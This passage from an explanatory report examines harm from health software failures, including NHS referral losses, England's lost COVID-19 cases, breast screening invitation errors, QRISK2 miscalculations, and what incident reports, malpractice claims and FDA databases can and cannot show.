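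Remy's best point was that VA should count how many orders went unfilled under the old system. The inspectors declined because the old system rejected invalid orders immediately. That is a good enough answer for this fault, but orders can also go unfilled for other reasons. The patient with swollen legs first asked for new stockings in September 2020, and nobody had scheduled the appointment when the old system shut down a month later.

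In April 2023 VA stopped installing the system at further hospitals, except one in North Chicago that it runs jointly with the Department of Defense. By then it had acknowledged linking the system to four patients' deaths. In March 2024 the inspector general reported on a death in Columbus, Ohio, where a scheduling error in the record system had kept staff from following up a missed mental health appointment. The inspectors also named inadequate care from clinicians as a contributing factor. In December 2024 VA announced that installations would restart in 2026 at four hospitals in Michigan, and the rollout has since resumed.

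### An adult dose for a four-year-old

In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients across the National Health Service (NHS) without assigning blame, and the law protects what staff tell its investigators. In November 2025 it published a review of the summaries of 112 investigation reports that it and its predecessor had published since 2018. Of these reports, 63 had findings about electronic patient records. The problems lay in the design of the software, how hospitals had introduced it, or the lack of a system.

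The review describes the case of a four-year-old girl who needed a blood thinner. Her doctors agreed on 100 units per kilogram of body weight, twice a day. She weighed about 15.2 kilograms, so each dose should have been 1,520 units. The order in the prescribing software was for 15,000 units, nearly ten times as much, which would have been right for a patient weighing 150 kilograms. She received five doses over three days, a total of 75,000 units instead of 7,600, and this contributed to bleeding around her brain.

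The hospital had recently extended the software from its adult wards to its children's department. To prescribe the drug, the doctor chose from a "quick list" of preferred adult strengths. The software then filled in a dose automatically, which the doctor had to replace by hand with the child's dose. The doctor did not do this correctly, and the hospital had not set up any check that would have stopped the order. A simple limit of, say, 200 units per kilogram would have allowed the correct order and blocked any dose above 3,040 units for this child.

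A warning from the software's maker that the quick list held adult strengths might have helped whoever set up the software for children, but the hospital could have found this out by opening the list. According to *Greater than the individual* (Bowgen, 2026), a sponsored article by an investigator at a commercial firm, staff told HSSIB that, before the system arrived, they had been concerned about bringing it to the children's ward, and some could not recall any training on it. If this is accurate, the hospital lacked a way for these concerns to delay the go-live. HSSIB found the same weakness elsewhere. Staff described few ways to raise concerns about record systems, and little action when they did. Hospitals also had few opportunities to tell each other what they had learned, so a second children's department could load the same adult list without having heard what happened at the first.

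Another case in the review involved no software fault. After a family doctor (GP) contacted a hospital, it discovered that one of its units had not been sending some discharge summaries for about a year. These letters tell a GP what happened in hospital and what to do next. The unit used the same software as the other wards but had its own way of signing off the letters, which nobody had clearly defined. The hospital checked every affected summary and found several near misses and one patient who had come to harm. As in Spokane, the warning came from outside, because nothing on the sender's screen shows that a letter or appointment is missing. Telling patients and GPs when to expect a letter, and whom to call if it doesn't come, may be the easiest way to be open.

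### Referrals that dropped off the list

GPs in England usually refer patients to specialists through the NHS e-Referral Service (e-RS), which places each referral on a worklist at the hospital. Staff work through the list, accepting referrals and booking appointments. HSSIB's *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (October 2026) found that the service also removes any referral on which nobody has acted for 180 days, a rule intended to keep long lists from slowing it down. The investigators found incidents in which the service had removed referrals under this rule before the patient had an appointment, without the hospital's knowledge, and others in which referrals had disappeared for reasons nobody could establish.

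A referral that entered a worklist on January 5, 2026 would have dropped off on July 4. This time limit affects the patients who have waited longest at the clinics with the longest delays. It also makes the list look shorter, which a manager could easily mistake for progress.

Staff at the Spokane hospital had never heard of the queue, but the 180-day rule was public. *Appointment slot issue data extract*, a guidance page for hospitals from the NHS e-Referral Service (e-RS), states the rule exactly and explains how to use a data extract to find referrals more than 180 days old that still need attention. The page appears to be old, because it also applies the rule to Choose and Book, the system that e-RS replaced in 2015. It says that hospitals that follow the guidance will have a complete record of their referrals in their own administration system. The designers had published both the hazard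 and a remedy, but evidently some hospitals did not follow the guidance, and patients still fell off the list. Staff would have noticed these referrals if the worklist had warned them at 150 days, or if referrals had stayed on it until someone closed them.

Earlier in the same investigation, HSSIB had looked at "advice and guidance", in which a GP asks a specialist a question through e-RS before or instead of making a referral. HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems* (2026) reports that good communication between GPs and specialists had helped patients, but that poorly introduced or poorly monitored schemes had contributed to delayed and missed diagnoses. Some local schemes required GPs to ask for advice when national policy would have let them refer directly. *Pause to A&G expansion urged over patient safety concerns* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that two patients had died while waiting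 for a specialist to respond. One had epilepsy and repeated seizures. The GP's request for advice went unanswered for a month, and an urgent referral then went unanswered too. The GP needed someone at the other end whose job was to reply. Better information about the software would have made little difference, because the GP knew that no answer had come and tried again.

Northern Ireland has had a larger problem with referrals. *Encompass failures affected 44,657 referrals, including 1,423 for suspected cancer* (Love Ballymena, 2026), a local news report based on a minister's letter, describes communication failures in Encompass, the region's shared health record system. The letter also sets out reviews of patient safety. Clinicians in Spokane had to read individual records to find out how many of the lost orders had mattered, and clinicians in Northern Ireland will have to do the same for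 the affected referrals.

### What coroners add

Coroners in England and Wales investigate deaths that are unexplained, violent or unnatural. If an inquest reveals a risk of future deaths, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever could reduce the risk. The concern raised in a report may not have caused the death that was investigated, so these reports are better evidence of hazards than of causes.

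In January 2026 Hassan Shah, assistant coroner for Northamptonshire, issued a report about Akhona Moyo, an autistic, non-verbal four-year-old boy who had died of a brain tumor in November 2022. According to Digital Health's *Coroner calls for hospital access to GP notes after child's death*, Shah concluded that the boy could have survived with earlier admission, an earlier scan and earlier treatment to reduce the pressure in his skull. Doctors at Northampton General Hospital could not read his GP notes electronically. The report, reproduced in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Akhona Moyo*, adds that the hospital's new record system held only the hospital's own notes. A separate county-wide record listed GP visits and medicines but left out the detailed entries. A child who cannot describe a headache depends more than most patients on what others have written down. Every doctor who gave evidence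 already knew about the gap, so documenting it would not have given them the information they needed from the notes.

On September 28, 2026, Catherine Wood, coroner for Kent and Medway, issued a report about Adegboye Mukaila, who had sickle cell disease. Bone (2026), in *Trust linked to sickle cell death had failed electronic patient record standards*, writes that a response to the report revealed that the electronic patient record at the hospital trust where Mukaila died did not meet the standards of NHS England's program for modernizing hospital records. (A trust is an NHS organization that runs one or more hospitals.) This finding concerns the trust's software in general and does not establish that a better system would have saved Mukaila. That depends on what staff needed to know, when they needed it, and whether the record prevented them from finding it. Publishing a list of trusts that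 fall short would be reasonable, because boards and regulators could press them to improve. It would help patients less, because they seldom choose their hospital in an emergency.

Bowgen writes that staff at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in Sheffield did not realize that Darnell Smith's vital signs needed checking every hour, because the software did not prominently display the care plan in his record. Smith died two weeks later. Software documentation would have been a poor remedy, since a nurse who doesn't know that a plan exists has no reason to look up where to find it.

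### How common, and compared with what

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so their investigations cannot show how often it goes wrong. The 56 percent figure (63 of HSSIB's 112 reports) is a share of investigations, and HSSIB picks its subjects for what they can teach. HSSIB notes that it has not yet investigated some areas of record systems. It only launched its investigation of what happens when these systems stop working in January 2026, and *Electronic patient record systems risk from loss of functionality* gives spring 2027 as the expected date for the results.

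A few counts come closer to a rate. In May 2024 BBC journalists found that nearly half of the trusts with an electronic patient record had reported problems with it, including three deaths at two trusts. HSSIB's review cites this figure. It counts trusts that reported problems, so trusts that log faults more thoroughly look worse, and a trust with one minor complaint counts as much as one with a thousand. Healthwatch England's *One in seven patients stuck in a GP referrals 'black hole'* (2025) reports a survey in which 14 percent of people had had this kind of trouble with a referral, down from 21 percent in 2023. That figure includes referrals that went astray through human delay or poor communication, and it does not show how many were lost by a computer.

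A single case also cannot show what would have happened without the system. Some of HSSIB's 63 reports implicate record systems only because the hospital did not have one, or had an electronic system for prescribing alongside paper notes. Suppose that a hospital handles 10,000 referrals a year and loses 300 of them on paper, then buys software that loses 100. Investigators who arrive after the switch can find up to 100 patients whose referrals the software lost. They have no reason to look for the 200 patients who got their appointments but whose referrals would have been lost on paper.

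## Failures in public-health systems that reached many people at once

Clinicians could find out whom the lost orders in Spokane had harmed by opening the patients' records. Harm is harder to trace in public-health systems, which mostly deal with people who feel well and have no appointment. These systems use a rule to select people from a database, such as every woman of a certain age registered with certain clinics, and a mistake in the rule affects everyone it covers. People left out by mistake seldom know to complain, and no clinic is expecting them. *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology* notes that a fault in health software, unlike most other risks to patients, can harm many people in one event, and that clinicians often report such faults well after the fact. In a public-health system there may be no such reports at all. The harm to each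 person is also usually a small change in risk, so officials have to estimate the total with statistics, and their estimates can be badly wrong.

### England's lost COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020 England relied on contact tracing to slow the spread of COVID-19. Laboratories sent positive test results to Public Health England, then the national public-health agency, which passed them to NHS Test and Trace. Staff there asked infected people whom they had recently been close to and told those contacts to isolate.

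The BBC's *Covid*, a news report from that October, explains how cases went missing. The companies that ran the tests sent in their results as text files, and an automatic process at Public Health England copied these into Excel templates. The agency's developers had chosen an old file format, XLS, which can hold only 65,536 rows. Each case took up many rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the process left out the rest. The government disputed that the old format was to blame, but its own explanation also involved a size limit, which it said some files had exceeded as testing grew.

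A reporting fault left out 15,841 COVID-19 cases between September 25 and October 2, 2020, nearly a quarter of all cases in those eight days, according to the BBC's figures. Three-quarters of the missing cases should have been reported in the last three days. According to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), staff found the fault on the night of Friday, October 2, and had sent the missing cases to contact tracers by 1 a.m.

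Everyone who tested positive had received the result on time, along with advice to isolate, but their contacts, perhaps 48,000 people, had heard nothing from the tracers. On the Monday, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament that tracers had reached 51 percent of the infected people (*Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*). Harding (2020), the head of NHS Test and Trace, wrote to a parliamentary committee that tracers eventually reached 79 percent and notified 76 percent of the contacts those people named.

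The row limit is a published property of the file format, but the agency needed a record showing that national contact tracing depended on it, and someone to watch for case numbers reaching it. The agency could also have caught the fault without knowing anything about Excel, by comparing the daily number of positive results that laboratories sent with the number that reached the tracers. In the last three days, the gap averaged almost 4,000 results a day.

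### Did the delay kill anyone?

In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, the economists Fetzer and Graeber (2020) treated the accident as a natural experiment, a situation in which chance divides people into groups roughly as random assignment would. Some parts of England lost many more cases than others, apparently by chance. If the delay made the virus spread more, infections should have grown faster afterwards in the areas that had lost more cases.

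Public Health England had published the total number of missing cases but no breakdown by area, so the researchers first had to work out where the cases had gone missing. For tests taken between September 20 and 27, they compared the number of positive results known on October 2 with the number known in mid-November. They counted the difference, 7,242 cases across 315 local districts, as late referrals.

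Fetzer and Graeber used a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, two districts each had 10 new cases a day per 100,000 people before the accident. One then lost 6 cases per 100,000 and the other lost 3. Over the next six weeks, the first district averaged 21.8 new cases a day per 100,000 and the second 20. The epidemic grew in both, so the growth alone is not evidence that the lost cases caused infections. But the first district had 3 more lost cases and 1.8 more new cases a day, or 0.6 a day for each extra lost case. Fetzer and Graeber's main estimate, from all the districts together, was also about 0.6. Over 42 days, that comes to about 25 extra infections for each late referral.

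In an earlier version of *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, Fetzer and Graeber used several methods to estimate that the contact-tracing accident led to between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths. They advised against taking these totals at face value because infections cross district borders and epidemics do not grow linearly. The published version (2021) instead reports that prompt tracing was associated with 63 percent fewer later infections and 66 percent fewer deaths.

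These findings depend on the assumption that the districts that lost more cases were not already heading for a worse October. They may have been, because a district with more infections in late September had more cases to lose. Fetzer and Graeber therefore compared districts whose epidemics had looked alike in the weeks before and accounted for 55 other characteristics, such as age and jobs. They also checked that late reports from unaffected dates did not predict growth in the same way. The estimates barely changed. But these checks cannot fully exclude an outbreak that took off in the same week as the accident, when universities were filling up with students.

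The effect is also suspiciously large. Johns Hopkins' *Does contact tracing work?*, an appraisal of the 2020 paper, noted that an infected person had only about three contacts outside the household. For one late referral to produce 25 infections, those contacts would have to catch the virus implausibly often and tracers would have to be implausibly good at stopping them from passing it on.

A later study, *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023), used the actual list of lost cases. It compared 15,285 of them with 43,742 other people who tested positive at community sites around the same days, then traced two further rounds of contacts through the national records. The accident had delayed tracing by about three days.

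| | Lost cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Days from test to completed tracing (median) | 6 | 3 |
| Direct contacts whom tracers completed | 51% | 58% |
| Infection among contacts' own contacts, outside the household | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Infection among contacts' own contacts, all settings | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Hospital admission among contacts' own contacts | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Infections outside the household did rise, as expected when people don't know they should isolate. Across the contacts in the study, the differences come to about 60 extra infections among direct contacts and 30 in the next round of transmission. To reach even Fetzer and Graeber's lower total, each of those 90 infections would have had to lead to about 1,400 more within six weeks. Deaths were very rare in both groups, and Findlater and colleagues found no sign that the delay had increased them.

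But their study covers only contacts whom infected people named, and it could have missed a small rise in deaths. The accident may also have affected the comparison group. Fetzer and Graeber found that the share of contacts reached within a day fell from over 80 percent to just over 60 percent and stayed low for about three weeks, probably because the backlog had overloaded the tracers. If so, the accident slowed tracing for both groups, and comparing them understates the harm. Several of the researchers also worked for the UK Health Security Agency, the successor to the agency that had lost the cases. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is awkward that they had the list while Fetzer and Graeber, who had requested a breakdown under freedom-of-information law, were still waiting when they wrote their paper.

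The accident probably led to some infections that prompt tracing would have prevented, but a toll of 1,500 deaths is hard to reconcile with what happened to the contacts. A 2025 review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, rated the British evidence on contact tracing inconclusive overall. If tracing was having little effect at the time, a three-day interruption could not have done much harm.

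### The breast screening letters

England has screened women for breast cancer since the late 1980s. In most areas a mobile X-ray unit visits every three years, and the local screening service invites all the women there who were born in certain years. The software uses calendar years, not birthdays. A woman first invited in the year she turns 50 is invited again in the years she turns 53, 56, 59, 62, 65 and 68. Her next invitation would fall in the year she turns 71, outside the program's age range of 50 to 70, so she doesn't get one. A neighbor first invited in the year she turns 52 gets her last invitation in the year she turns 70, so both women get seven.

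The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found no document that defined this range exactly, and screening services interpreted it in different ways. In November 2013, officials issued a new service specification, which sets out what the NHS pays screening services to do. It required them to offer women another screening within 36 months of the last one "until they reach the age of 71". Read literally, this entitled a woman last invited in the year she turned 68 to an eighth screening. But no minister had decided to change the policy, and nobody had changed the software or told the screening services, whose letters still informed women that routine invitations stopped at 70. When the reviewers asked, none of the three responsible organizations could establish how the specification had been approved.

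In late 2017 and early 2018, while checking new national data, Public Health England noticed that the software was excluding some women aged 69. The suspected cause was the algorithm for AgeX, a trial that offers extra screening to women just below and above the usual ages. The trial's researchers and one of the agency's quality leads explained that the software was following its original design. After taking legal advice, the agency still treated the 2013 specification as the policy and counted every woman who had not been screened in line with it. The count went back to 2009, four years before the specification existed.

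On May 2, 2018, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that 450,000 women had missed their final invitation to breast screening because of a computer fault. Hunt had chosen the highest possible count to avoid leaving anyone out, and it included women who had moved away or died. The official estimates fell over the rest of the year.

| 2018 | Women who missed an invitation | Lives possibly shortened |
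|---|---|---|
| March (advice to ministers) | About 206,000 | |
| May 2 | 450,000 | 135 to 270 |
| June 4 | 174,000 | Fewer than 75 |
| December | About 5,000 | 0 to 34 |

The June figures come from Digital Health's *Hunt reveals revised breast cancer IT scandal figures* (2018), but the reviewers give 195,565 women for the same announcement. Health services eventually offered about 122,000 women an extra screening. The last estimate of deaths is from a ministerial statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Breast Screening Review* (2018). That estimate probably covers more than the 5,000 women, since 34 deaths among 5,000 would make one missed screening more than ten times as dangerous as the May estimate implied.

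The 5,000 cases were genuine failures. Staff had to type the same selection criteria into two separate programs and sometimes got them wrong. Some women moved between areas, or turned 71 while their local service was running late. A few missed out because of a flaw in the trial's algorithm, which worked out ages from a date that staff entered for each group of invitations. If they entered January 2016 for a group whose screening had begun in December 2015, the software treated a woman born in December 1945 as a year too old, and the trial's random draw could then exclude her. The company that maintained the software had queried this use of the date in 2009. The official responsible told it by email to carry on, although people knew that services entered the date in different ways. Somebody therefore knew of the weakness before it caused women to miss a screening, and the screening services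 might have entered the date more carefully if the official had sent them the answer too.

For everyone else on the list, the missing definition mattered more than any software. If officials had written down the birth years the program covered, they could have counted the missed women with a database query. Without that, the number depended, and to some extent still depends, on which document is taken to be the policy. The reviewers thought the specification had been a mistake and that, if it had neither changed the policy nor given women a legitimate expectation of an eighth screening, there had been no incident. They admitted that one could argue the opposite, because the specification was a public document. Even an agreed count of missed invitations would not establish the number of deaths, because experts disagree about how much women of this age benefit from screening.

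The announcement itself caused some harm. According to Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*, Hunt told Parliament that the range of 135 to 270 came from statistical modelling and that the true number might be considerably lower. The BBC's headline, *Breast screening error 'shortened up to 270 lives'*, gave only the top of the range. Two days later, Hiom (2018) objected in *Breast screening error*, an article for the charity Cancer Research UK, that women needed reassurance and not misleading statistics. Many women stayed anxious until they had the results of their extra screening. Local screening services learned of the announcement only on the day it was made, and a national helpline sometimes gave callers incorrect advice.

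Public Health England had declared an incident in January and told ministers in March, so the women had already waited months when Hunt went to Parliament. The reviewers thought that he was right to tell Parliament on the advice available, but they faulted the advice itself. The agency had not properly considered what the trial's researchers and its own specialist told it, and it had not reconciled the specification with what screening services actually did. Any of those services could have explained that many women had their last invitation at 67. More openness among the professionals in January would probably have produced a more accurate number in May, and Hunt could also have announced the problem without a number. Most women who answered the reviewers' survey said that their trust in the program had not fallen, though they may not be typical of the women who got a letter.

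The program now has a clearer rule. Since September 2018 the software has used women's birthdays, according to the University of Oxford, which runs the AgeX trial.

### Seven years of wrong heart scores

Public-health programs also reach people through ordinary appointments. GPs in England used a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, partly to decide whom to offer preventive drugs. Several makers of GP record systems built it into their software. In April 2016 one of them, TPP, found that the version in its SystmOne software had "code mapping" errors. GP records store diagnoses and medicines as codes, which the software has to translate into the calculator's inputs, such as whether the patient has diabetes. If it translates a code wrongly, the calculator still produces a score that looks normal.

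Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported in *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* that TPP had disabled the tool on the instructions of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain. An NHS letter to GPs, also published by Pulse, warned that scores as far back as 2009 might be wrong if the software had filled in the form from the patient's record. Doctors who had cleared the form and typed in the details themselves had received correct scores. Digital Health reported the number of patients affected in *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

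The regulator confirmed that the errors had made some scores too high and others too low, that TPP had fixed them by June, and that GPs would contact patients who had received incorrect scores (MHRA, 2016). It told patients to keep taking their medicines and described the overall risk to those affected as low. That may well be true of each patient. An error of two points hardly matters to someone whose real risk is 25 percent, but it can matter a great deal near 10 percent, the level at which NHS guidance recommends offering a statin. Even a low risk to each patient can also mean many people harmed in a large group. If the errors had led to one additional heart attack or stroke for every thousand patients, which is an invented figure, 270 people would have had one. The MHRA's statement gives no estimate of how many scores fell on the wrong side of a treatment threshold, so readers could not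 check whether the risk was low.

Following up affected patients took much longer than fixing the fault. TPP sent its customers lists of affected patients on June 9, 2016, and the NHS then alerted practices that had since taken on some of those patients. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices a TPP-funded payment of £6.50 for each affected patient whose record they reviewed. Practices had until October 31, 2017, eighteen months after TPP found the fault, to start any treatment those patients needed. They could decline the offer, so it did not guarantee every patient a review.

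Unlike the women missing from the screening lists, these patients saw a doctor, but that didn't help, because a score of 8 percent looks as plausible as one of 12 percent. The calculator's public website gave correct scores throughout, so TPP, a regulator or a GP could easily have found the fault by entering the same hundred patients in both versions and comparing the results. A published set of test patients with their correct scores would have made this a routine check after every software update. The NHS has lists of the affected patients, so researchers could measure the harm by comparing their heart attacks and strokes with those of similar patients at practices that used other software, much as Findlater and colleagues did for the lost COVID-19 cases.

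## What incident reports, legal claims and recalls show

Few faults in health software lead to a public inquiry. Many leave no record, and others leave only a short report to a hospital or regulator, a lawsuit, or a recall notice. Researchers have gathered hundreds of these records at a time and sorted them by type of fault and by what happened to the patient. These collections are good evidence of what can go wrong but poor evidence of how often, because nobody knows how many faults went unreported.

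### From a fault to a report

In an invented example, a record system drops a blood thinner from a patient's medication list. The regulator hears about it only if a nurse notices the gap, suspects the software rather than a colleague, finds time to fill in a form, and works for a hospital that passes the form on. If half of the remaining faults are lost at each of these four steps, 1 in 16 reaches the regulator.

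In the United States, makers of medical devices, which include some software, must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries involving their products. They must also report malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Shuren (2010), then head of the agency's device center, explained these rules to the Institute of Medicine's committee. Hospitals must also report, but doctors' offices need not, according to a law firm's note, *Obscure FDA device reporting exemptions draw patient and provider concern*. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. The agency receives several hundred thousand reports a year, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, and publishes them without identifying details in a database called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on many kinds of product, which was due to replace MAUDE that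 May.

A device report shows that someone told the FDA about an event and suspected that a device contributed to it. It does not establish that the device was to blame, or even that the event happened as described. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that these reports alone cannot show how common an event is or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are wrong, and the agency lacks information on how often people use each device. The public database may also omit reports that makers filed under special exemptions. A dated report can still show when a maker or regulator first had a warning, which matters in disputes over who knew what. It may also describe a fault well enough for another hospital to check its own system for it.

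In 2010 these rules had little effect on electronic health records, the most important kind of health IT. The FDA considered them medical devices but, as Shuren told the committee, had chosen not to enforce its requirements on their makers. It therefore learned of faults in them mainly from voluntary reports.

### The first American counts

In February 2010, Shuren told a panel that advised the government on health IT that the FDA had received 260 reports of malfunctions in such systems over two years, including 44 reported injuries and 6 reported deaths. Health Imaging's *Washington looking at safety risks associated with HIT* describes systems that opened the wrong patient's record, wrote one patient's data over another's, lost data, got doses wrong by several orders of magnitude, or could not work with another maker's software. Shuren thought the reports might be only the "tip of the iceberg".

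David Blumenthal, the official in charge of promoting electronic records, told a Boston audience in April 2010 that the evidence was "anecdotal and fragmented" at best, according to MedCity News' *EMR related death are anecdotal feds top doc says* (2010). That was a fair description of 260 unverified reports, but the government could expect only fragmentary evidence because the FDA was not enforcing its reporting rules on the makers of electronic records.

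Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012) searched the same database more carefully in *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology*. Among 899,768 reports from January 2008 to July 2010, they found 1,100 that seemed to concern health IT. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, 678 remained, describing 436 events. Of these events, 46 harmed a patient, 4 of them fatally. Nearly half of the 436 events were hazardous circumstances, meaning that something could have hurt a patient.

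In December 2010, Shuren told the Institute's committee that the FDA had counted about 370 reports over a slightly longer period. The two searches probably used different terms and definitions, so any total from this database depends partly on the search method. A total of reports will also count some events more than once.

The database also missed a lot of harm. At the VA hospital in Spokane, clinicians who looked for harm from a single fault found 54 cases of moderate or major harm, more than the 46 harmful events that Magrabi and colleagues found for the whole country over two and a half years.

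A 2016 chapter by Magrabi and colleagues lists several collections from elsewhere, which have similar limits. Australia's national system received 117 reports about health IT between 2003 and 2005. None involved a death, but 38 percent described adverse consequences from delayed care. In the Netherlands, software played a part in 16 percent of 4,416 reported incidents. Most of these happened because someone had selected the wrong drug, and two patients died.

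Pennsylvania's hospitals filed 3,099 reports about electronic records between 2004 and 2012. Analysts at the state's Patient Safety Authority found these in the state's reporting system and sorted them by type of problem, according to Marella, a program director there. Only 15 involved harm. The hospitals filed 1,142 of the reports in 2011, more than twice as many as the year before. More hospitals were using electronic records by then, and staff may have become better at recognizing software faults, so the increase does not show that the software was getting worse.

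Kim, Coiera and Magrabi (2017) pooled this kind of evidence in a systematic review, which AHRQ PSNet summarizes. They found 34 studies from 2004 to 2015, of which 18 (53 percent) linked software problems to harm or death. That percentage is a share of studies, not of software faults, and a study with one injury among thousands of reports counts as much as one with many deaths. The review does show that researchers in many settings, using different methods, found injured patients.

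### When the maker investigates

Swedish law requires the maker of a medical device or health IT system to investigate when staff report a fault, so the quality of staff reports can be checked against the maker's conclusions. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* (Jabin, Steen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for 37 incidents.

Staff described what they could see. The researchers classified 11 of the original complaints as "no output", meaning the system had failed to produce something it should have. After the makers' investigations, only one problem remained in that category, while the number of incidents classified as wrong settings rose from 4 to 11. In three incidents, the reporter had recorded no injury, but the investigation found harm or an adverse event.

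The researchers also classified each cause as human or technical. They could classify 32 incidents both before and after the investigation, and the classification changed for 15 of them. Eight went from technical to human, six from human to technical, and one from human to both. Makers would usually rather blame the user, so the split of eight to six is more even than one might expect, though 15 incidents are too few to rule out bias. The categories are also loose. Of the 11 incidents caused by wrong settings, the researchers classified seven as technical, three as human and one as both.

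The researchers received only reports that makers had fully investigated, so these 37 incidents were the well-documented ones. Even so, the makers' accounts of four incidents were missing or not detailed enough to classify. The principal investigator asked the organization that supplied the reports for more detail but got no reply.

In a second study, *Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports*, Jabin, Pan and Nilsson (2024) asked 55 people in hospitals across Sweden for reports, and five responded. By asking contacts to suggest others, they got 98 reports from 15 contributors, including 38 from one quality manager in Uppsala. Of the 90 incidents that involved patients' details, such as a wrong dose or a missing record, 12 percent had harmed a patient and 47 percent had inconvenienced one. The researchers attributed 64 percent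 of the problems to human factors.

In the FDA's reports, by contrast, Magrabi and colleagues had classified 96 percent of the problems as machine-related. American software is unlikely to be so much worse than Swedish software, or Swedish staff so much more careless, as to explain the difference. The FDA asks for reports of problems with devices, while a hospital's own incident system collects accounts of what staff did. A hospital deciding whether to spend money on training or on better software should not rely on either figure alone.

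### Malpractice claims

A malpractice claim usually gets closer attention than an incident report because money is at stake and each side has a reason to examine the other's account. CRICO, an insurance group owned by Harvard's medical institutions, runs a large database of such claims. *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims* (Graber, Siegal and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the claims that CRICO's staff had coded in 2012 and 2013 and found 248 involving health IT, less than 1 percent of the total. More than 80 percent of the 248 involved moderate or severe harm. Most concerned medication, diagnosis or a complication of treatment, and 146 came from outpatient care.

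Chief Healthcare Executive's *EHR Vulnerabilities Lead to Severe Harm, Death for Patients* describes some of the cases. One patient may have died because an order for blood was late. In another case, a doctor ordered amoxicillin despite an alert that the patient was allergic to it, and the patient had an allergic reaction. The analysts found a problem with the system in 58 percent of the claims and a problem with its use in 63 percent, so at least 21 percent involved both. This overlap fits the view of software and staff as one system better than the view that only one of them is at fault.

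A later study gives reason to treat the insurer's labels with caution. Krevat, Samuel and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings*, examined 238 outpatient claims that CRICO had coded as involving both a diagnosis and the electronic record. Two physicians read the summary of each claim, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 199 claims were about diagnosis. Among these, they judged that the record had potentially contributed to the error in 122, about half of the original 238, and had not contributed in 44. They could not tell in the other 33. Of the 122 claims, 112 involved testing, such as ordering a test or interpreting its result.

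The Doctors Company, another malpractice insurer, closed 7 claims in 2010 in which electronic records had contributed to an injury, and an average of 22.5 a year in 2017 and 2018, according to Electronic Health Reporter's *Electronic Health Record Data Show Concerns Continue Over Injury Claims*. Far more doctors were using electronic records by then, so claims could triple without any rise in the risk to each patient. Claims are also slow to appear. Those that Krevat and colleagues studied closed between 2015 and 2021, but some of the injuries dated back decades, to software that hospitals have since replaced.

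### Why the counts can't be compared

How often a fault appears to hurt patients depends mostly on who collected the cases.

| Collection | Cases involving health IT | Cases with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FDA, Health Imaging | 260 reports | 44 injuries and 6 deaths (19%) |
| Reports to the FDA, Magrabi and colleagues | 436 events | 46 (11%) |
| Pennsylvania hospitals, Magrabi and colleagues | 3,099 reports | 15 (0.5%) |
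| Swedish hospitals, Jabin and colleagues | 90 incidents | 12% |
| Malpractice claims, Graber and colleagues | 248 claims | More than 80% moderate or severe |

Almost every legal claim involves an injury because patients rarely sue over a near miss. Pennsylvania's hospitals reported thousands of near misses, so only a tiny share of their reports involved harm. Neither share is the probability that a software fault will injure someone, because calculating that requires knowing how many faults occurred. Calculating the risk to patients requires knowing how many people the software served. Incident reports provide neither number.

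Comparing hospitals by their number of incident reports can be badly misleading, because staff at some hospitals report a larger share of harmful events than staff at others. In an invented example, two hospitals each treat 10,000 patients a year, and faulty software contributes to harm in 100 patients at each. Staff at the first trust their managers and report one harmful event in five. At the second, a manager once disciplined a nurse over a report, and staff now report one in fifty. The first hospital files 20 reports and the second files 2, so the first looks ten times worse even though the rate of harm is the same.

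Now suppose that the first hospital learns from its reports and halves the harm, to 50 patients. Staff see that reporting works and start to report every second event, so the hospital files 25 reports, five more than before. A newspaper that ranked hospitals by number of reports would penalise it, even though it had become both safer and more open.

One remedy is to look for harm in a second way and check how much of it staff had reported. Suppose reviewers read a random half of each hospital's records for the year and find 50 harmful events at each. At the first hospital, staff had reported 10 of those 50, or one in five, so its 20 reports imply about 100 harmful events. At the second, staff had reported 1 of the 50, so its 2 reports also imply about 100. The method is expensive because reviewers must read 5,000 records at each hospital. It also tends to underestimate the total, since events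 that nobody wrote down are often the same ones that nobody reported.

Most national estimates have not been checked in this way. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality once estimated that electronic records, if fully adopted, could be linked to at least 60,000 adverse events a year. But the agency based this figure on error rates in other industries, as Magrabi and colleagues explain in their chapter, so even its order of magnitude is uncertain.

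Hospitals under-report harm for several reasons. ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices and studies patient safety, ranked poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth among ten concerns in *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026). TechTarget (2026) reports that ECRI attributes under-reporting partly to overcomplicated reporting systems. Dana Siegal, who worked on the malpractice study, said in Health Data Management's *Health IT mistakes can hurt patient safety* that people are "very reticent" to admit errors, and called for a culture of transparency.

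Makers have a legal duty to report incidents, but they have to judge whether their product may have contributed, and a report can be used as evidence against them in court. A company that reports doubtful cases also risks looking worse than a less candid rival.

### Reports about AI devices

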